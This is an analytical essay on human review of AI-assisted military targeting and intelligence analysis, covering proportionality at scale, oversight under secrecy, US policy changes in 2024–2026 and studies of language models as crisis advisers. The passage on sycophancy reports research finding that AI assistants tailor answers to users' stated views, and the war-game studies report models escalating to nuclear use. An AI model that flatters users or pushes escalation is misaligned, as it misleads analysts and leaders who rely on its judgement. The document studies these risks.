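The law of war forbids some attacks, such as those that deliberately target civilians, but it never requires an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than the law allowed, partly for moral or practical reasons and partly because they could not find the rest. Shereshevsky and Shany call this gap between what the law permits and what armies do the principle of restraint. An AI system that finds targets quickly removes one reason for the gap.

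In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human team might identify 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. The law forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to their military advantage, but a commander applies this test to one attack at a time. Suppose each strike would probably kill one civilian, and each target is important enough to make that lawful. Strikes on the human team's targets would kill about 100 civilians, and strikes on the AI's would kill about 18,250. Careful review of each case would not lower either number, because the reviewer would have no unlawful strike to reject.

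Even if officers rejected half of the AI's suggestions purely out of distrust (algorithm aversion), they would still approve more than 9,000 targets a year, about 90 times as many as the human team could have found.

An article from Georgia Tech (2026) cites *The Washington Post*'s report that AI helped the US military hit 1,000 targets within a day of starting its attack on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Much of the preparation may have taken place over months, so the figure doesn't show that anyone reviewed a target in 86 seconds.

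AI also reduces the number of people involved in targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to identify targets, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller team may make fewer mistakes, but far fewer people can notice a mistake or object.

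Shereshevsky and Shany propose a stricter proportionality test for strikes that rely on AI. The law could presume that such a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allow AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. A fixed number would also leave total civilian harm unlimited, since an army could carry out any number of strikes just below it. A daily or weekly cap on targets would limit the volume of strikes directly, though commanders would resist one during an offensive.

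Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. Nobody knows whether a state determined to destroy as much as the law allows would destroy much less without AI, because it might find enough targets by hand. Aircraft and ammunition also limit how many strikes an army can carry out, and if those run short first, a longer list of targets makes little difference. A better system might spare civilians by distinguishing more accurately between lawful and unlawful targets. These objections concern the size of the effect, and they don't show that reviewing each target well is enough to limit the overall harm.

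### Bias against groups remains untested

None of these experiments measured whether reviewers treat people differently because of ethnicity, religion or nationality. The aircraft task involved no people to discriminate against, and the Israeli study compared sources of intelligence, not groups of people targeted. The finding about vengefulness comes closest, because it concerns hostility towards an enemy. But it shows only that hostile officers approved more strikes overall, not that they accepted weaker evidence for strikes against one group than against another.

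JUSTICE points out that military AI can favour one group over another because its training data overrepresents some people. If an army has watched one town more closely than its neighbour, a system trained on the fighters the army found may treat habits common in that town as signs that someone is a fighter. Westmark's enforcement records made foreign nationals look risky in much the same way. At 50 targets a day, such an error would affect many people before anyone noticed a pattern.

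An officer could correct the error, ignore it or make it worse through selective adherence, and the existing experiments can't show which is most likely. Researchers could test this with the method Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used with Dutch civil servants. They would give officers the same intelligence about a man, changing only his name and home town, and compare how often the officers approve the strike when the AI's recommendation is wrong.

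## Organising oversight in defence and intelligence agencies

If an army ran this experiment and found that its officers accepted weaker evidence against men from one town, it would probably classify the result. Oversight of civilian agencies depends heavily on outsiders, who can't normally read a military target list. In civilian cases, journalists examined Amsterdam's model, campaigners obtained the DWP's fairness analysis, and a tribunal member explained why Robodebt was unlawful.

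Suppose an intelligence agency's tool rates Karim, a baker, as a probable courier for an armed group because his phone travels the same road every week as the phones of known members. An analyst, Lena, can rule him out, put him under surveillance or pass his name to a targeting team. Karim doesn't know he is on a list, so he can't produce delivery receipts to explain his trips. If the agency watches him for a year and finds nothing, it may conclude that he is innocent or that he is careful. If a targeting team is already following his van, Lena may have only minutes to decide. No outsider can check how often the agency is wrong about tradesmen who use that road.

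Investigators may be unable to establish whether a person killed in a strike was a fighter or a civilian. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes, each on one person its AI tool identified as a fighter. Investigators later establish that 54 were fighters and 6 were civilians, but can't identify the other 40. The true share of mistakes is between 6% and 46%. A force that counts every unidentified person as a fighter will report 6%, and one that leaves them out will report 10%. An honest report would give the full range of 6% to 46%.

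### Which civilian safeguards survive

| Civilian safeguard | Under secrecy | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | Survives if there are hours, not minutes | Rules set beforehand on what evidence a file must contain |
| Enough time per case | Survives if commanders accept fewer cases | A limit on names per shift |
| Logs of recommendations and decisions | Survive, in classified form | None needed |
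| Blind re-examination | Survives, though the truth may be unknown | A cleared team from another unit |
| Seeded cases | Too dangerous in live targeting | Exercises with known answers |
| Error rates by group | Survive in part | Comparisons by region, language or religion, where known |
| Notice and appeal | Mostly lost | Cleared advocates, and listings that expire |
| Public inventories and audits | Mostly lost | Inspectors general, cleared auditors, legislative committees |
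| A rule for stopping the tool | Survives | None needed, if someone outside the operation can use it |

Speed is a weaker reason to skip human review than it sounds. A crew facing an incoming missile can't wait for a review, but there is usually time to review a list of suspected couriers. A commander can decide in advance which kinds of target always get a full review.

Test cases with known answers belong in exercises, because an invented person planted in live targeting data could get a real person killed. Organisers can use old intelligence about people whose identities were later confirmed, change the names and home towns, and run the exercise at the pace of a real operation. They should interpret good scores cautiously, because even a team that catches all 20 wrong recommendations in an exercise could have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it catches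 100 out of 100, that figure falls to 3%.

Appeals are the hardest safeguard to replace. In some British cases that involve secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence on the person's behalf, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. An advocate for Karim could point out that the phone data fit a delivery round, but couldn't ask him which villages buy his bread. An agency could still have advocates challenge a random sample of listings, and could let every listing lapse after six months unless an analyst makes the case again from the original documents.

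Reviews after operations can reveal some of what appeals would have revealed. Reviewers need to see each recommendation as it appeared on the officer's screen, including those the officer rejected. They should also take evidence from hospitals, families and journalists, which an army can do without disclosing its own evidence. A force that investigates only strikes reported in the news will learn mostly about strikes with many witnesses, so it should also investigate some chosen at random.

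### Auditors who can see the secrets

US agencies have inspectors general, officials who investigate their own agency and report to both its head and Congress. They can read classified files, but they are not fully independent of the president. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, is harder for a president to control. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review GAO published in October 2026 of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. GAO compared them with six tenets for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo, one of which encourages continuous monitoring.

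Officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

These answers came from the officials themselves, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects can't represent 300. But the finding on monitoring is serious even if it applies only to those three, because an armed force can't discover that its reviewers have become careless if nobody checks their work. The review also shows that a cleared auditor can publish useful findings about secret projects without revealing targets.

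### The American rules of 2024

Until June 2026, the main US rules came from the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-25. It covered the intelligence agencies and any other agency that used AI in a national security system. A separate framework published with it contained the detailed lists.

The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, and from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies also could not circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output without warning its readers.

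NSM-25 set minimum practices for a second category, "high-impact" uses. Agencies had to weigh benefits against risks, assess the quality of the data, test the system, mitigate unlawful discrimination, train and assess its users, provide human oversight and keep monitoring. NSM-25 also required an annual inventory of high-impact uses, whistleblower protections and a waiver process. It identified automation bias as a risk that training might fail to address.

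This system was close to the civilian one and shared its weak point, the "principal basis" test. An agency could have argued that Lena's independent review took her tool out of the category, as the Office of Personnel Management later argued about hiring. Outsiders would have found this much harder to notice and object to in secret work.

### What replaced them

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* says he rescinded NSM-25 because it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and fostered a dangerous dependence on single vendors. The new memorandum directs agencies to adopt advanced models faster and to buy them from several companies.

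NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for lawful use "at every level of command". It doesn't specify what a reviewer must see, how long a review should take or who checks the reviewer. An agency could therefore know whom to blame for Karim's death without having done anything to prevent it.

The testing provisions are more concrete. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each term. Controllability, for example, is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range and a training curriculum. These tests could measure how often Lena's tool is wrong, but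 they would measure how often she notices its errors only if the agencies decide to test people and tools together.

Under NSPM-11, agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and their use must respect the Constitution and privacy law. The memorandum doesn't mention automation bias or discrimination against groups. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum contains nothing to replace the framework's prohibited uses and minimum practices. EPIC also criticises its references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. Karim, a foreigner abroad, already had little protection under US privacy law, but he loses NSM-25's explicit commitment to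 human rights and international humanitarian law.

Two former officials see less of a break, in separate assessments written for the Council on Foreign Relations and published together as *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He notes that it moves testing in-house, whereas the Biden administration had relied on voluntary tests by a civilian standards body, and that it makes assurance a term of contracts. But he thinks it leaves open who decides what AI may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to settle that.

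Michael Horowitz, a former senior Pentagon policy official who studied automation bias in the aircraft experiments, finds "more continuity than change". He approves of the emphasis on commanders' responsibility but doubts that this White House will apply it. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption.

Horowitz is right that both presidents made commanders accountable. But EPIC's criticism matters more for human review, because an auditor can check whether an agency monitored a system or trained its staff, and can hardly check whether it met a general duty to remain accountable.

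NSPM-11 gave officials until 3 September to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems. The policy should be consistent with M-25-21, the civilian memorandum, as far as is appropriate. It could bring back impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight, or leave most of them out. NSPM-11 does not require officials to publish the policy, and an accompanying annex is classified.

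In October 2026 the Pentagon acted on a different kind of bias by issuing contract terms for language models, which MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes. The terms apply the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles" and give contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice about an output that seems to violate them. The principle of truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty, which could help an analyst. But the civilian purchasing memo behind the principles doesn't bind national security systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

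### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is its policy on weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, explained that the phrase "human in the loop" didn't appear in the directive, though people often assume that it requires one. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and certain autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use.

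That review may have had little effect. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that officials can waive it in cases of urgent military need, and quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The rule may have deterred risky projects, or nearly everything may have fallen outside it. A tool that only proposes names to an officer is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, so a system like the one that flagged Karim could avoid this review even if the officer contributed very little to the decision.

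NSPM-11 ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by 3 September. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warned that the update could radically change American policy, whereas Horowitz considered an update sensible and already expected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. No news reports of a revised directive had appeared by early December, though the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it.

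The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the new text as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. According to the doctrine, relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be accurate, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice.

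### How an assistant hardens an existing view

Much of the harm in intelligence work comes from bias in judgement, which can mislead a government even if its tools treat every group alike. Suppose an analyst, Lena, starts with even odds that Karim is a courier. His phone's movements are four times as likely if he is a courier than if he is not, so the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI tool that used the same movements also rates him a probable courier. If Lena counts that rating as separate evidence of equal strength, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If she also counts the agreement of an allied agency that uses the same tool, she reaches 98%. She should have stayed at 80%, because neither the rating nor the ally's agreement added any evidence to the phone data.

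Intelligence analysts treated uncertain judgments as settled long before they had AI. The US Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that some judgments about Iraq's weapons relied on earlier ones without carrying over their uncertainty. A language model makes this mistake easier to make, because it can turn a doubtful report into a confident paragraph, which another office can then feed into its own model.

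The assistant may also adapt to the person using it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to give answers that matched the user's stated views. Newer models may do this less, but the wording of a request would matter even with a perfectly neutral model. If Lena asks for the evidence that Karim is a courier, she will get a list of such evidence.

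If the defence minister, the foreign minister and the intelligence chief each ask their staff for an assessment, and all three offices use the same model and reports, the prime minister will hear three advisers agree. Their advice may look independent, but one mistake by the model could have misled them all.

### Independent views, dissent and competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have three main remedies for this, all older than language models, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

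An agency can have two analysts assess the raw evidence separately before either sees the AI's rating or the other's view. This prevents double counting, provided they don't share a summary. Independence matters most for the first judgment. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters of world events to work alone or in teams, and the teams did better. So Lena and her colleague should record their views separately and then argue about them. However, the tournament scored questions that events soon settled, and Karim's case may never be settled.

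Assigned dissent means giving someone the job of arguing against the prevailing view. Israel's military intelligence created a unit for this after the surprise attack of 1973, and Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023. That failure shows that leaders can hear assigned dissent without changing course, though it doesn't show that the unit was useless. In experiments, Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated better thinking than people playing devil's advocate, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that real disagreement did more than assigned disagreement to reduce one-sided searches for information. An agency should therefore look for the analyst who actually doubts that Karim is a courier, and protect her career, before it appoints a devil's advocate.

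Agencies teach the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses more widely than any other structured method. Lena would list the possible explanations: the suspect is a courier, a baker, or a baker forced to carry messages. She would then mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. The method should help her notice that the phone data, her strongest reason for suspicion, fit all three.

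In the best-known test of analysis of competing hypotheses with intelligence analysts, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 of them to use the method or not on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Those trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. One study of 50 analysts on a single task isn't enough to reject the method, but an agency shouldn't treat a completed matrix as proof of careful thought. A matrix filled in by a language model would be even weaker evidence, since the model could repeat the error in the original rating.

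### Language models as crisis advisers

In 2025, Jensen and colleagues at CSIS published the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, which tests what language models recommend in international crises. They tested seven models, all released in 2024, on 400 expert-written scenarios covering military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven showed some bias by country, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

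Some of that difference could be defensible, because countries have different forces and allies. But a minister who consults one model does not see what another model would have recommended, or what the same model would recommend to a different country. Newer systems have replaced all seven, so an agency should test its own model the way it would test a summarising tool, by changing only the country names in a scenario.

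The problem persists in newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Playing a leader in a war game is different from advising a real one, and a model may treat the game as a contest to win. Human players also do things in war games that they might never do in office. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with older language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. Telling the models that the simulated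 players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the models' choices. A leader who asked such a model to play a panel of hawks and doves might therefore get much the same advice from every member.

None of these studies measured whether leaders decide better with a model's advice than without it, which is what a government needs to know before using one. In the nearest equivalent of Westmark's test, researchers would randomly assign experienced officials to handle an invented crisis alone or with the model, and would also run the model alone. Because nobody can say for certain what the right decision is in an invented crisis, researchers could instead plant a false report and see which teams discover it, or count how many options each team considers before choosing force.

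### Reform before AI advises on war

Erskine and Miller (2024), in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, warn that leaders may defer to AI output, so AI may influence decisions to use force well before any government lets a machine make them. In the same collection, Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht recommend educating developers, whose early design choices can be hard to reverse. NSPM-11 orders training for "relevant personnel", which need not include the politicians who decide on war. Those politicians probably need training most, since they may first see the system's conclusions in a crisis, unlike an analyst who may use it daily.

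Training alone is a weak remedy, because warnings made little difference in the civilian experiments, so governments should also change how advice reaches leaders. A cabinet could require at least one assessment written from the original reports without AI, and every other paper could list the model used and the sources that model read. The prime minister would then know whether three advisers who agreed had relied on the same model. The independent assessment will take time, so officials have to prepare the team before a crisis begins.

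Ashley Deeks, a law professor, suggested in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023) that decisions to deploy such systems could be modelled on US covert action law, which requires the president to approve each action in writing and inform the congressional intelligence committees. Similar duties for the riskiest uses of AI would give outsiders with security clearances a chance to object, in place of the public approval that Green wants for civilian tools. This could work for a few systems, but not for 300 projects, and committee members would need technical staff to help them understand what they were told.

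Congress has considered narrower rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). In October 2026, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the defence committees from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

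A requirement for human authority would rule out a machine that kills without human authorisation, but an officer could satisfy it by approving Karim's name in 20 seconds. A more modest proposal, in legislative text held in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, would require the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any waiver under Directive 3000.09, including the reasons, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. Committees could likewise require the Pentagon to report each year, in secret if necessary, how many AI recommendations officers received, how long they spent reviewing them and how many planted errors they caught in exercises.
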